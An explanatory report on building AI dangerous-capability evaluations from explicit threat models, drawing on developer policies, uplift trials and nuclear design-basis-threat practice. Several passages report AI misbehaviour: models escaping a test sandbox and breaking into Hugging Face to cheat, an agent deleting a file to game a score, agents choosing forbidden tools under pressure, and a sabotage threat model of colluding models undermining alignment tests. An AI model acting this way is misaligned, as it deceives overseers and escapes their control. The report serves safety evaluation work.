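# Deriving Dangerous Capability Assessments from Explicit Threat Models

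## What is a threat model, and how does a capability test follow from one?

A dangerous capability assessment examines whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause it without human direction. It consists of a set of tests and the reasoning used to interpret them. Large AI developers run these assessments around the release of a model and use the results to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the assessments usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

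A threat model is an explicit account of how a specified harm could come about, and ideally designers write it before they write any tests. It provides the context needed to interpret a test score. A model that answers hard virology questions might be a danger or a study aid, depending on who has it, what they already know and what else stands between them and an attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay by Carter Musheno for CSIS, a Washington think tank, similarly counts a skill as a dangerous capability only if it loosens a real constraint on a believable route to harm.

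### The parts of a threat model

A threat model starts from a harmful outcome and its scale. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests treating a harm as "extreme" if it causes tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The threat model then names a threat actor, which is the person, group, state or AI system it assumes will cause the harm. The actor's baseline is what it could achieve without the AI model under assessment, using its own skills and money and whatever is already on the internet. The harm pathway is the ordered list of steps from intention to harm. A complete threat model also names the target, the defences around it, and the part that AI plays.

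CSIS pictures the relation between actor and baseline as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and its height represents the difficulty of causing the harm, not its severity. The actor's existing expertise, materials, premises or staff form part of the ladder, and AI may add some of the missing rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment adds very little for someone with no centrifuges, but it might add more for a state programme with engineers and industrial plant.

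Uplift is the improvement over the baseline that is due to the AI model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which describes real cases of misuse, uses the word for the difference between harm with AI and harm without it, and looks for that difference in speed, scale and depth. Tests before release can only measure performance on tasks, so in those tests uplift has the narrower meaning of improvement in task performance.

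Developers and evaluators sometimes use the same risk terms with different baselines. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a guide from the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular), Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) separate absolute risk, which comes directly from the AI system, from marginal risk, the increase over what other technology and public information already allow. They add residual risk, the increase that remains if nobody gets past the safeguards. In the *Risk Report* (February 2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, marginal risk instead means the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk means the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Readers can therefore check a claim that marginal risk is low only if it specifies the baseline.

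### Where the method comes from

Threat modeling comes from computer security. Shostack, in *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, points to Edward Amoroso's 1994 work on attack trees as one of the better-known early attempts to give it structure. At Microsoft, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, asked product teams to check each design against six categories of threat, including impersonating users, tampering with data and gaining privileges. They observed that sophisticated attacks involve several steps and that a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link. Software engineers therefore look for the attacker's easiest step so they can harden it, while assessors of AI models look for the hardest step, because a model's help there would change the outcome most.

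*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) sorts threat modeling methods by whether they start with the assets to protect, the attacker, or the software. Work on dangerous capabilities mostly starts with the attacker, so it shares a problem Shostack noted: attackers' resources and motives are hard to estimate for a product that ships into many different settings.

The other source is the engineering of hazardous technology. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, hold that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They define risk as the set of all the answers,

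R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. They reject the common formula "probability times consequence", since it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. Critics of a well-known study of reactor safety had objected that any list of scenarios is finite and so incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick's reply was to add one more entry, s₍N+1₎, for everything that nobody has thought of, and to ask what probability it deserves. In AI assessment the corresponding worry is the coverage gap, a route to harm that no threat model, or no test derived from one, addresses.

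Shevlane and colleagues applied much of this to general-purpose AI. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, and asked that tests cover as many plausible threat models as possible. Some entries, such as long-range planning, are enabling capabilities, meaning general abilities that many threat models require. Shevlane and colleagues did not derive each capability from a scenario, which the later guides try to do.

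### Capability, propensity and risk

Shevlane and colleagues also distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do, and most later work keeps this distinction. Dangerous capability evaluations test capability, and alignment evaluations test propensity. Neither kind of evaluation on its own measures risk, which is the likelihood and size of harm. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean, which is a hazard to everyone but a great risk only to someone crossing it in a rowboat. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, likewise treats dangerous capability as a potential, because actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters are applied to its output. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI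 Risk Management*, complain that published estimates of AI risk mostly stop at capability scores. They argue that these scores are inputs to a risk model, and that decision-makers need the risk model's output, in units of harm and likelihood.

In a misuse scenario, a person supplies the intention, and the model's propensities matter mainly through its willingness to refuse. When an AI system initiates the harm, its propensities are part of the scenario. CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it obediently helps a criminal, and misaligned without being dangerous. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 involved both danger and misalignment. Models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

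Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. This lets capability testing proceed while the model's propensity to cause harm is unknown. The rule is cautious and does not address how likely misuse or misalignment is, so a developer whose model has the capabilities must use safeguards and evidence about the model's behaviour to complete its safety case.

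### From threat model to decision

The derivation of a test runs through six stages:

threat model → bottleneck → sub-capability → proxy task → score → decision

A bottleneck is a step whose difficulty largely determines whether the whole pathway succeeds. A sub-capability is an ability needed for one step and narrow enough to test separately. A proxy task is a safe, scorable task that stands in for a dangerous one.

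Gekker and colleagues work through an example that starts with the decision. An official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system and worries that it could let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. Experts will interpret the results, and the assessment covers only the coming year and the official's own jurisdiction. These limits rule out some scenarios. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plant, for example, nobody needs to model an attack on one. The official then narrows the threat actor to insiders, meaning developers who work at the infrastructure. The test can therefore leave out general programming skill, which insiders already have, and reconnaissance from outside. It focuses on the ability to move from one system to another inside a network while still running malicious code. A model reaches the threshold if it writes code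 that does this and causes damage in 10% of attempts, tested against the security products that such facilities must use.

Each stage rests on an assumption that later stages cannot correct if it is wrong. Choosing a bottleneck means assuming that the pathway is right and that this step is what stops the actor. As an example of how this could fail, the Frontier Model Forum says a model may do badly at devising novel biological threats and still help an attacker in a way nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses.

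The move to a sub-capability assumes that a model could supply what the attacker lacks. Anthropic's February report sets radiological and nuclear weapons aside for now because lack of access to materials holds those attackers back more than lack of knowledge does (the company continues to study nuclear risks with the US Department of Energy). The boundaries between sub-capabilities are partly a matter of convenience. Gekker and colleagues allow that finding software vulnerabilities could count as one ability or several, and advise choosing whichever division suits the test and the decision.

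Evaluators who use a proxy task assume that success on the safe task predicts success on the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, warns that it often may not, especially where people and AI work together. It proposes a numerical index of how similar two tasks are, and a requirement that proxies first predict results on similar tasks, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. A proxy could meet that threshold and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Some proxies are poor for simpler reasons. Gekker and colleagues found that a student hacking competition popular with evaluators included puzzles that had little to do with security, such as finding a path through a maze.

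Evaluators who use a score to measure an ability assume that the result reflects that ability, but a model may have seen the answer in training, refused to try, or found a way around the task. In one debugging test that Gekker and colleagues describe, the goal was to output the contents of a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, output nothing, and earned a nearly perfect score.

Finally, the decision assumes that the threshold marks a real change in danger. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends settling the threshold before testing, because a dispute over what a result means does more damage than a dispute over the design. Gekker and colleagues also want some tasks set below the threshold to track progress. An easier task of this kind serves as a precursor task if a model is expected to pass it before gaining the dangerous capability.

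If a step is truly a bottleneck and the model fails at it despite a serious effort to draw out its best performance, the developer can conclude that the model lacks the capability, which is called a rule-out. A pass shows only that one obstacle has weakened. According to the Frontier Model Forum, once a model gets past every bottleneck that experts can identify, developers tend to adopt precautionary safeguards or simulate a long stretch of the pathway. Testing that stretch in a single run is called an end-to-end test, and it does not depend on anyone having picked the right bottleneck. For a model well behind the frontier, developers often skip these tests and show that it scores below an older model they already consider safe.

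### Three ways to produce a score

Automated tests give a model fixed questions or computer tasks and score the results with a program. They are quick and easy to repeat, but many are only indirectly related to what an attacker would do.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe the model for the help a real attacker would want. They can follow up on surprising answers, which fixed questions don't allow, but their findings are usually judgements rather than numbers.

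An uplift trial is a controlled experiment that compares people who have the AI model with people who do not. It comes closest to measuring uplift, but it is expensive. Its organisers also inevitably remove some obstacles, such as finding a laboratory or deciding what to aim for.

Anthropic's February report uses all three methods for biological weapons. In the trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Separately, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days. Outside specialists helped build the automated tasks.

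### What a published threat model looks like

The same report states each threat under five fixed headings. The table condenses two of its four threat models, one in which an AI system initiates the harm and one in which people do. (Anthropic has since published a successor, which has three threat models according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong.)

| Heading | Sabotage by an AI model | Known chemical or biological weapons |
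|---|---|---|
| The threat | A model with wide access inside an AI developer or a government manipulates decisions or plants security flaws | Individuals or groups with modest resources attempt mass murder |
| Role of AI | Causes the harm autonomously | Lifts novices towards expert level, well beyond what the public internet allows |
| Potential magnitude | A very large rise, such as 50% or more, in the likelihood of another top-priority catastrophe | Catastrophic for biological weapons, lower for chemical ones |
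| Likelihood | Very unlikely where people closely review the work of a limited model; highly plausible where models work like senior staff with little oversight | Past attacks were rare, with limited casualties; AI could materially raise the odds, with much uncertainty |
| Why it has priority | Damage near the top of the range, and early practice with problems that other threats will raise | Even a modest rise in risk matters, defences are hard to build, and warning may be absent |

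CSIS has a different list, of six things an evaluation should measure: the harmful outcome and its threshold; the actor and the capabilities it already has; the bottleneck that the model eases; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the human interventions and physical constraints that remain; and whether the capability also helps defenders.

Both formats identify an outcome, an actor and a contribution from AI. Anthropic's format better explains why a threat deserves attention, which the CSIS list takes for granted. But it has no separate headings for the baseline, the bottleneck or the defences, so these may appear anywhere in the text or not at all. A test designer needs all three, and CSIS asks for them. Gekker and colleagues also recommend specifying the decision that the test informs and the score that would change it, which both formats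 omit.

Anthropic gives its thresholds elsewhere in the report, beside the evaluations. In the biological uplift trial, the threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8 times the control group's score. Anthropic finds it hard to infer from strong test results how much help a real attacker would get over months of work, because it does not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge (practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to write down), and the tests use proxies for the dangerous tasks.

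## Who is the attacker assumed to be, and what do they already have?

The significance of a model's test score depends on who the attacker is and what they already have. Suppose a model can troubleshoot failed laboratory experiments as well as a trained virologist. A novice could not get that advice from a textbook, but may have no laboratory in which to follow it. An expert team already has most of the knowledge, so the model mainly saves it time, but the team can act on anything new it learns. A state programme employs its own specialists and may gain almost nothing until the model can do what they cannot.

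Anthropic reached different conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6 for known chemical and biological weapons than for novel ones, partly because it assumed different attackers. For known weapons, it assumed attackers with modest resources and kept the model behind its stronger safeguards. For novel weapons, it assumed better-equipped attackers, such as teams with expert backing. It judged that the model could not yet give well-resourced attackers uplift in developing novel weapons, and could not help novices enough for them to develop such weapons at all.

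### Six attributes

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes threat actors by six attributes. They include technical sophistication (skill with AI models), prior domain knowledge (skill in biology, chemistry or hacking), operational infrastructure (what the actor already has) and financial capacity (what they could buy).

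| Attribute | Tiers, from least to most capable | Test settings that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: writes prompts. Intermediate: runs their own copy of a model. Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models. Expert: alters a model's weights (its learned parameters). Pioneer: makes breakthroughs | Whether testers use prompts alone, add software tools, or fine-tune the model (train it further) |
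| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed. Aware: can follow a protocol. Educated: can plan an approach. Skilled: troubleshoots alone. Authoritative: has mastery and innovates | Whom to recruit, and which sub-steps to supply as hints |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one to four people. Group: up to about 12, with an informal leader. Specialised: up to 30, with defined roles. Structured: up to 100, with central command. Institutional: more than 100 | One participant or a team with divided work; one session or several |
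| Operational infrastructure | General: public resources. Privileged: access through an institution. Dedicated: purpose-built and self-controlled. Extensive: large facilities | The software, equipment and materials on offer |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; to $50,000; to $1 million; to $10 million; above that | Computing budget and number of attempts |
| Time horizon | Under a day; to a week; to a month; to six months; longer | Length of the run, including time to learn the test environment |

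One of Zhang's two worked profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology. The researcher works alone (siloed), can plan an approach in the field (educated) and uses a shared university laboratory (privileged). They have less than $1,000 and have pursued the aim for several months (the fourth time tier). Zhang rates their technical sophistication as intermediate.

This actor has already studied microbiology, so testing how well the model explains it would reveal little about him. Zhang suggests recruiting participants with doctoral or postdoctoral training and testing whether the model helps them with planning and logistics. His other profile is a criminal group of five with more money, more skill with AI, little knowledge of its targets and at most a week to act. For that group he recommends testing knowledge retrieval over several sessions. The label "moderately capable" would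 fit both profiles, so a test designer could not use it to choose between these tests.

### What developers' policies specify

Zhang also collected every description of a threat actor in the safety policies of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. He looked at cyberattacks and at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The most specific description came from Magic, a developer of coding models. Its 2024 policy describes an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million of compute and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester can work with that budget, duration and rough skill level, but the policy doesn't specify what access the attacker already has, whether they can fine-tune a model, or what probability counts as "substantial".

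Other policies rely on labels. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and Microsoft to "a well-resourced and expert actor". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* separates state from non-state actors and high skill from low. A tester could not tell from any of these labels whether to allow $5,000 or $5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are somewhat more concrete about novices, whom they describe as having a basic technical background. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no threat actor in either area, and Anthropic's describes none for cyberattacks. This falls short of the industry's own guidance, since the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to specify the threat actor in their scenarios.

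The omissions matter more because many of the same policies promise realistic tests. OpenAI, for instance, aims to match the high end of the effort real attackers would put into drawing out a model's abilities. Nobody outside the company can check that promise without knowing which attackers it has in mind. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions. Anyone can download and alter those models, and their developers cannot recall them.

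### One scale instead of six

An older approach places all attackers on a single scale. RAND, a US research organisation, devised it in 2024 for a study of how AI companies can prevent the theft of model weights. Its five operational capacity levels classify individual operations, because the same state may run both routine and top-priority ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to the theft of research ideas.

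| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional and opportunistic | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead |
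| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, with state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built up over decades |

Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. This suits a defender, who can pick a level and try to stop everything up to it, but it suits a test designer less well because real actors can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Magic's attacker has the money and time of OC3 but the skill and headcount of a much lower level. The graduate researcher has an OC1 budget, months to work and legitimate access to a laboratory.

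Insiders fit the scale poorly. RAND puts a disgruntled employee in OC3 beside a criminal syndicate because defending against either requires a similar investment, even though the employee has far less money and expertise. But capability tests for the two would differ almost completely, because the syndicate has to get into the organisation and the employee is already inside.

### Turning the profile into a test

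*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large uplift trial run for Amazon. Amazon's safety policy describes the actor only as "a non-subject matter expert", so the researchers had to choose a rule for recruiting people who fit that description.

For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The nuclear scenario had no education requirement because it was about smuggling material, which no course teaches. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants. Participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 in three of the four scenarios and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear one. Each participant received a page on the character's life and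 motives. The weapon and target were fixed, and participants wrote a plan for the remaining stages.

Gupta and colleagues left out people with no training because such people could not act on a model's instructions. They left out experts because experts can already plan such attacks and because most safety policies focus on people whom AI would newly enable. The second reason is a fair choice about what to study, but the first is an empirical assumption that a trial without experts cannot test. That assumption is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's worry about expert-backed teams and novel weapons.

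Specialists rated 19% to 69% of the model-assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon, as reflecting expert-level instruction. Compared with internet search, however, the model improved only the radiological weapons plans enough to meet the trial's criterion for uplift. (Amazon then changed the model, and it no longer exceeded the thresholds on retesting.) The negative results for the other weapons apply to near-novices and are weak evidence about a team of chemists.

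If the threat actor can only write prompts, testers can use prompts alone, including attempts to talk the model out of refusing. An actor at Zhang's expert tier could retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the test has to include fine-tuning. The actor's budget also matters. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could generate more text, so cheap tests understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

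A real attacker might have months, but participants in Amazon's trial had six hours on the first day, and one group returned for four hours on the second. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues instructed the specialists grading the plans not to mark one down for brief bullet points if its author could probably have filled them in. This corrects for missing detail, but not for what someone would have learned from weeks of failed attempts.

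**Number of attempts.** Testers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and about an 87% chance in 100 (pass@100). Zhang asks which figure better reflects an actor's time and money, but does not answer. It seems just as important that the actor can tell which attempt worked and can keep trying after a failure. Someone looking for a flaw in their own copy of a program can try 100 times and see each result. Someone who needs weeks in a laboratory to check each answer might manage five attempts, and an intruder in a closely watched network may get only one.

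The number of attackers also matters. RAND estimates feasibility for a single operation and warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. Zhang's attributes don't include how many people fit a profile. A model that gives each of 10,000 people a tiny chance of success could be more dangerous than one that greatly helps a single group.

### When the AI system is the threat actor

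Zhang wrote the taxonomy for human misuse, and several attributes change meaning when the AI system itself initiates the harm. Technical sophistication and domain knowledge both become part of the model's capability. Uplift no longer applies, because removing the model leaves no actor to serve as a baseline. Testers instead measure what the system can do with the access it has.

Infrastructure becomes the system's permissions, such as the code it can edit and the accounts it can use. In Anthropic's sabotage threat model, this access takes the place of a human attacker's money and staff. A system can exceed its permissions, however. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 first had to get out of their test environment. Organisational capacity becomes the number of copies running and their ability to coordinate. Anthropic's argument that its models could not undermine its alignment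 tests relies partly on the models' limited opportunity to collude. The time horizon becomes the length of task that the system can sustain before it fails or someone notices.

Zhang's attributes leave out motive, which the threat model now has to describe. Anthropic allows for a model that pursues dangerous goals persistently, one that does so only in some situations, and one that makes an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an agent that has no malice and is trying to finish its task. It gives models simulated dangerous tools, so they don't need to have the dangerous capabilities themselves. Each scenario offers a safe tool and a forbidden one that would achieve the same result, and explicitly warns against using the forbidden one.

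When the researchers then added pressure, such as deadlines or scarce resources, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% on their measure of the tendency to choose the forbidden tool. OpenAI's o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, although the tool's description and the warning stayed the same. The safe tool always returned an error, so the models had to either break a rule or fail the task. The scores therefore do not measure how often these models misbehave in ordinary work.

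### Are detailed profiles falsely precise?

Zhang's tiers allow 12,500 different profiles, and the evidence about real attackers is nowhere near detailed enough to tell them apart. The time tiers draw on a database of 1,360 US terrorism cases, of which only 272 had usable dates, and on how long hackers stay in a network before detection. Zhang treats both as rough proxies because the terrorism data cover preparation, while the hacking data cover an attack already under way. He also calls the top financial tier preliminary. Even his graduate researcher is hard to place, because Zhang rates them intermediate but describes someone with little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which matches the basic tier.

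Historical data is also an unreliable basis for thresholds. Gupta and colleagues based one of their thresholds on the share of past plots in which the plotters used a weapon, which was 55% for chemical plots (214 of 387) and 7% for radiological ones (3 of 42). Specialists gave the radiological plans written with the model an average 23% chance of delivering a weapon, which is well above the radiological threshold but would have been well below the chemical one. The radiological threshold rests on only three cases, so it could easily have been different.

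The problem is worse for states. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND's experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. Budgets are misleading here too. A state reuses tools it has already paid for, so another attack costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer.

Every test has participants, a time limit and a budget, so it assumes a threat actor even if the written profile is vague or missing. A critic of Amazon's trial can argue that $7,500 is too little, or six hours too short, and estimate the direction of the error. That would not be possible if the profile were only "a non-subject matter expert". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found similar vagueness throughout the policies of twelve developers. The policies'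 median score against 65 criteria from established risk management was 18%. Commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

There is therefore a much stronger case for writing the profile down than for believing its exact tiers. Nuclear regulators write a similar profile, called the design basis threat, which officially describes the attacker that a plant must be able to stop. Zhang would have developers register their profiles before they see results. Reports on people caught misusing AI may gradually improve the data behind the profiles. His taxonomy also accepts ranges, such as any time horizon up to a month, where an exact tier would be a guess. Testers could also change one attribute at a time. If a model looks safe when they assume a lone attacker with $7,500, and still looks safe when they assume $50,000, the exact figure hardly matters.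 If the result changes, the developer's decision depends on the budget it assumed.

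## How does nuclear security turn an assumed attacker into a test?

Since 1979, the regulations of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, have included an official attacker profile called the design basis threat. Plant owners design their security around this profile, and a trained team then plays the attacker by trying to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Nuclear regulators therefore have decades of experience turning an attacker profile into a test result.

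### The description and the evidence behind it

The US rule, *Purpose and scope* (section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), covers sabotage that releases radiation and theft of material that could go into a weapon. It gives the attackers nearly the same attributes in both cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, gives governments a more detailed template to fill in.

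| Attribute | Public US rule | Entries on the IAEA's form |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | One or more groups, or separate individuals, using one or more entry points; no figure | A figure |
| Skills and resolve | Military training, willingness to kill or die, enough knowledge to find vital equipment | Willingness to kill or die, planning and technical skills, funding |
| Weapons and equipment | Hand-held automatic weapons, explosives, incapacitating agents | Types of weapon, type and quantity of explosives, tools |
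| Insiders | Active or passive help for outsiders, plus a separate internal threat | Active or passive, violent or not, and the insider's job |
| Vehicles | Land and water transport; vehicle bombs on land or water | Approach by air, road, rail, water or underground |
| Cyber means | "A cyber attack" | Tools, expertise, persistence, influence over suppliers |

The NRC specifies the number of attackers and the size of the bomb only in non-public orders to plant owners. The public rule is about as vague as "a well-resourced and expert actor" in an AI developer's policy. But plant owners, inspectors and mock attackers all work from the same detailed version, while an outsider reading an AI policy cannot tell whether a detailed version exists.

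Under the IAEA's method, officials collect intelligence from several agencies and judge how credible it is. They then screen out attackers who could not cause serious harm or would not want to, group the rest into types, adjust the types for policy reasons such as cost, and tailor them to particular sites. The IAEA warns officials not to drop an attacker just because existing defences would stop them, since an operator might later remove a defence that no listed threat required. It also wants each attacker's attributes to be ones that could plausibly occur together, which rules out taking the most extreme value of each.

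*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how NRC staff did this. For each weapon or tactic, they asked who had used it, how often, against how well guarded a target, and whether the country was stable or at war. They chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells, and rejected a larger number partly because the authorities would be more likely to discover a bigger group before it attacked. The staff had to extrapolate because they had very little intelligence specific to nuclear plants.

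### Timing an attack

Operators next turn the profile into attack scenarios. The IAEA asks that each scenario include a path to the target, the time attackers need to get past each barrier, and the probability that each sensor detects them. A site can stop the attack only if

delay remaining after detection > response time

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers who have crossed the outer fence need 60 seconds to cross open ground, 120 to get through a building's outer door, 90 to get through an inner door and 60 to wreck the equipment, or 330 seconds in total. The guards need 200 seconds to get into position after an alarm. If a sensor on the fence detects the attackers, the guards are in position with 130 seconds to spare. If the first alarm comes from a sensor just inside the outer door, the attackers need only 150 more seconds, and the guards are 50 seconds late.

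The second sensor therefore does not improve the site's chance of responding in time, however reliable it is. If the fence sensor detects 90% of intruders, that chance is 90%. Now suppose the owner strengthens the inner door so that it holds for 150 seconds. The attackers then need 210 seconds after the second alarm, so the guards arrive just in time. If the second sensor works 80% of the time, independently of the first, the chance rises to 1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 98%.

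Every figure here depends on the attacker's profile. Better tools shorten the time at each door. An insider who disables the fence sensor cuts the chance to 80% with the stronger door and to zero with the original one. Operators need to repeat the analysis for other paths, because attackers who know the site will look for the weakest one.

### Mock attacks

Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight, so the NRC has tested them in force-on-force exercises since 1991. The mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. They try to reach a "target set", the smallest collection of equipment whose loss would cause a significant release of radiation.

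Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a longstanding critic of the NRC, reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that by 1998 mock attackers had won at 27 of the 57 plants the NRC had tested, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. He adds that more recently, about 5% to 10% of plants have failed each year.

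GAO staff watched three inspections at two sites. At one site, attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and may have reached their targets in two. In those two exercises, guards left posts covering a gap in the perimeter once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat included, although a real attack could involve more. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the site passed a second inspection.

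The exercises had other weaknesses. An employee's gestures may have revealed the attackers' targets to the guards, and attacks tended to start soon after the agreed period began. Because an exercise ended when the guards stopped the attackers, the inner defences often went untested.

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that plant owners will lead the exercises by 2028, with the NRC observing. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC will still choose the target but will stop labelling outcomes "effective" or "ineffective". An NRC official argued that owners know their plants best and that both sides will learn more without a verdict. Lyman had objected to a similar industry plan before 2001 because it gave owners too many ways to bias the results. Without these labels, it will be much harder to calculate a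 failure rate like the ones Lyman cites.

### Who decides how strong the attacker is?

The NRC added a vehicle bomb to the design basis threat after two incidents in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September 2001 attacks, it increased the number of assumed attackers, expanded their list of weapons and enlarged the bomb. It later proposed adding the new requirements to its general regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the proposed changes to those regulations included water vehicles, a broader insider threat and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with another assault.

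GAO found the 2003 process generally logical but had two serious criticisms. The first was that NRC staff had sent a draft to the industry while still analysing the intelligence. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents plant owners, objected to the size of the bomb, several weapons and the inclusion of a violent insider. Staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped some of the weapons, but kept the insider.

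The second criticism was that the commissioners removed two more weapons without explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably face. Staff had reported that one had turned up in caches in the United States, and that the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

NRC officials attributed the staff's changes to further analysis, and said detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' discretion. GAO concluded that the process created the appearance of industry influence, which falls short of proof. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further, telling a House subcommittee that the influence was inappropriate and the report shocking. Suspicion was reasonable because staff made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. The Department of Energy, which guards comparable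 sites, also kept weapons in its own profile that the NRC left out. According to GAO's follow-up, the NRC has since given another branch the job of first evaluating industry comments.

Cost is a legitimate consideration, and the IAEA expects it to lower the assumed attacker's capabilities in some cases. Its method makes this adjustment after the threat assessment, so a reviewer can see how much of the final profile comes from evidence and how much from policy.

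### Attackers above the limit

Someone still has to deal with the attackers that the profile leaves out. The IAEA tells each state to set a level of capability above which the state takes primary responsibility and the operator assists. In the United States, a 1967 provision exempts plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Officials worried at the time that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida. But GAO found no agreed definition of an "enemy", and the industry had used the phrase to argue for removing weapons from the profile. In 2003 the commissioners also made defence against air attack primarily the government's job.

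A regulator can also move this limit when the attackers have not changed. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many prescriptive security rules with performance criteria. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that this would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years and says plants would still be protected against credible threats. UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that owners could rely on local police instead of their own armed guards. Lyman adds that some reactor meltdowns would no longer count as sabotage if projected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. If he is right, a plant could pass against the same attackers because the definition of sabotage had changed.

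### Attackers who adapt

Path analysis allows for an intelligent attacker by looking for the weakest route. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked biological agents by risk, instead used a tree of successive events, including the choice of agent and target, production, release and the medical response. Banks, who criticised the model in a 2008 presentation, describes the tree as 18 levels deep.

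The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) objected that the department's model treated terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much harm the attack would do. The model also treated some of the defenders' choices as random.

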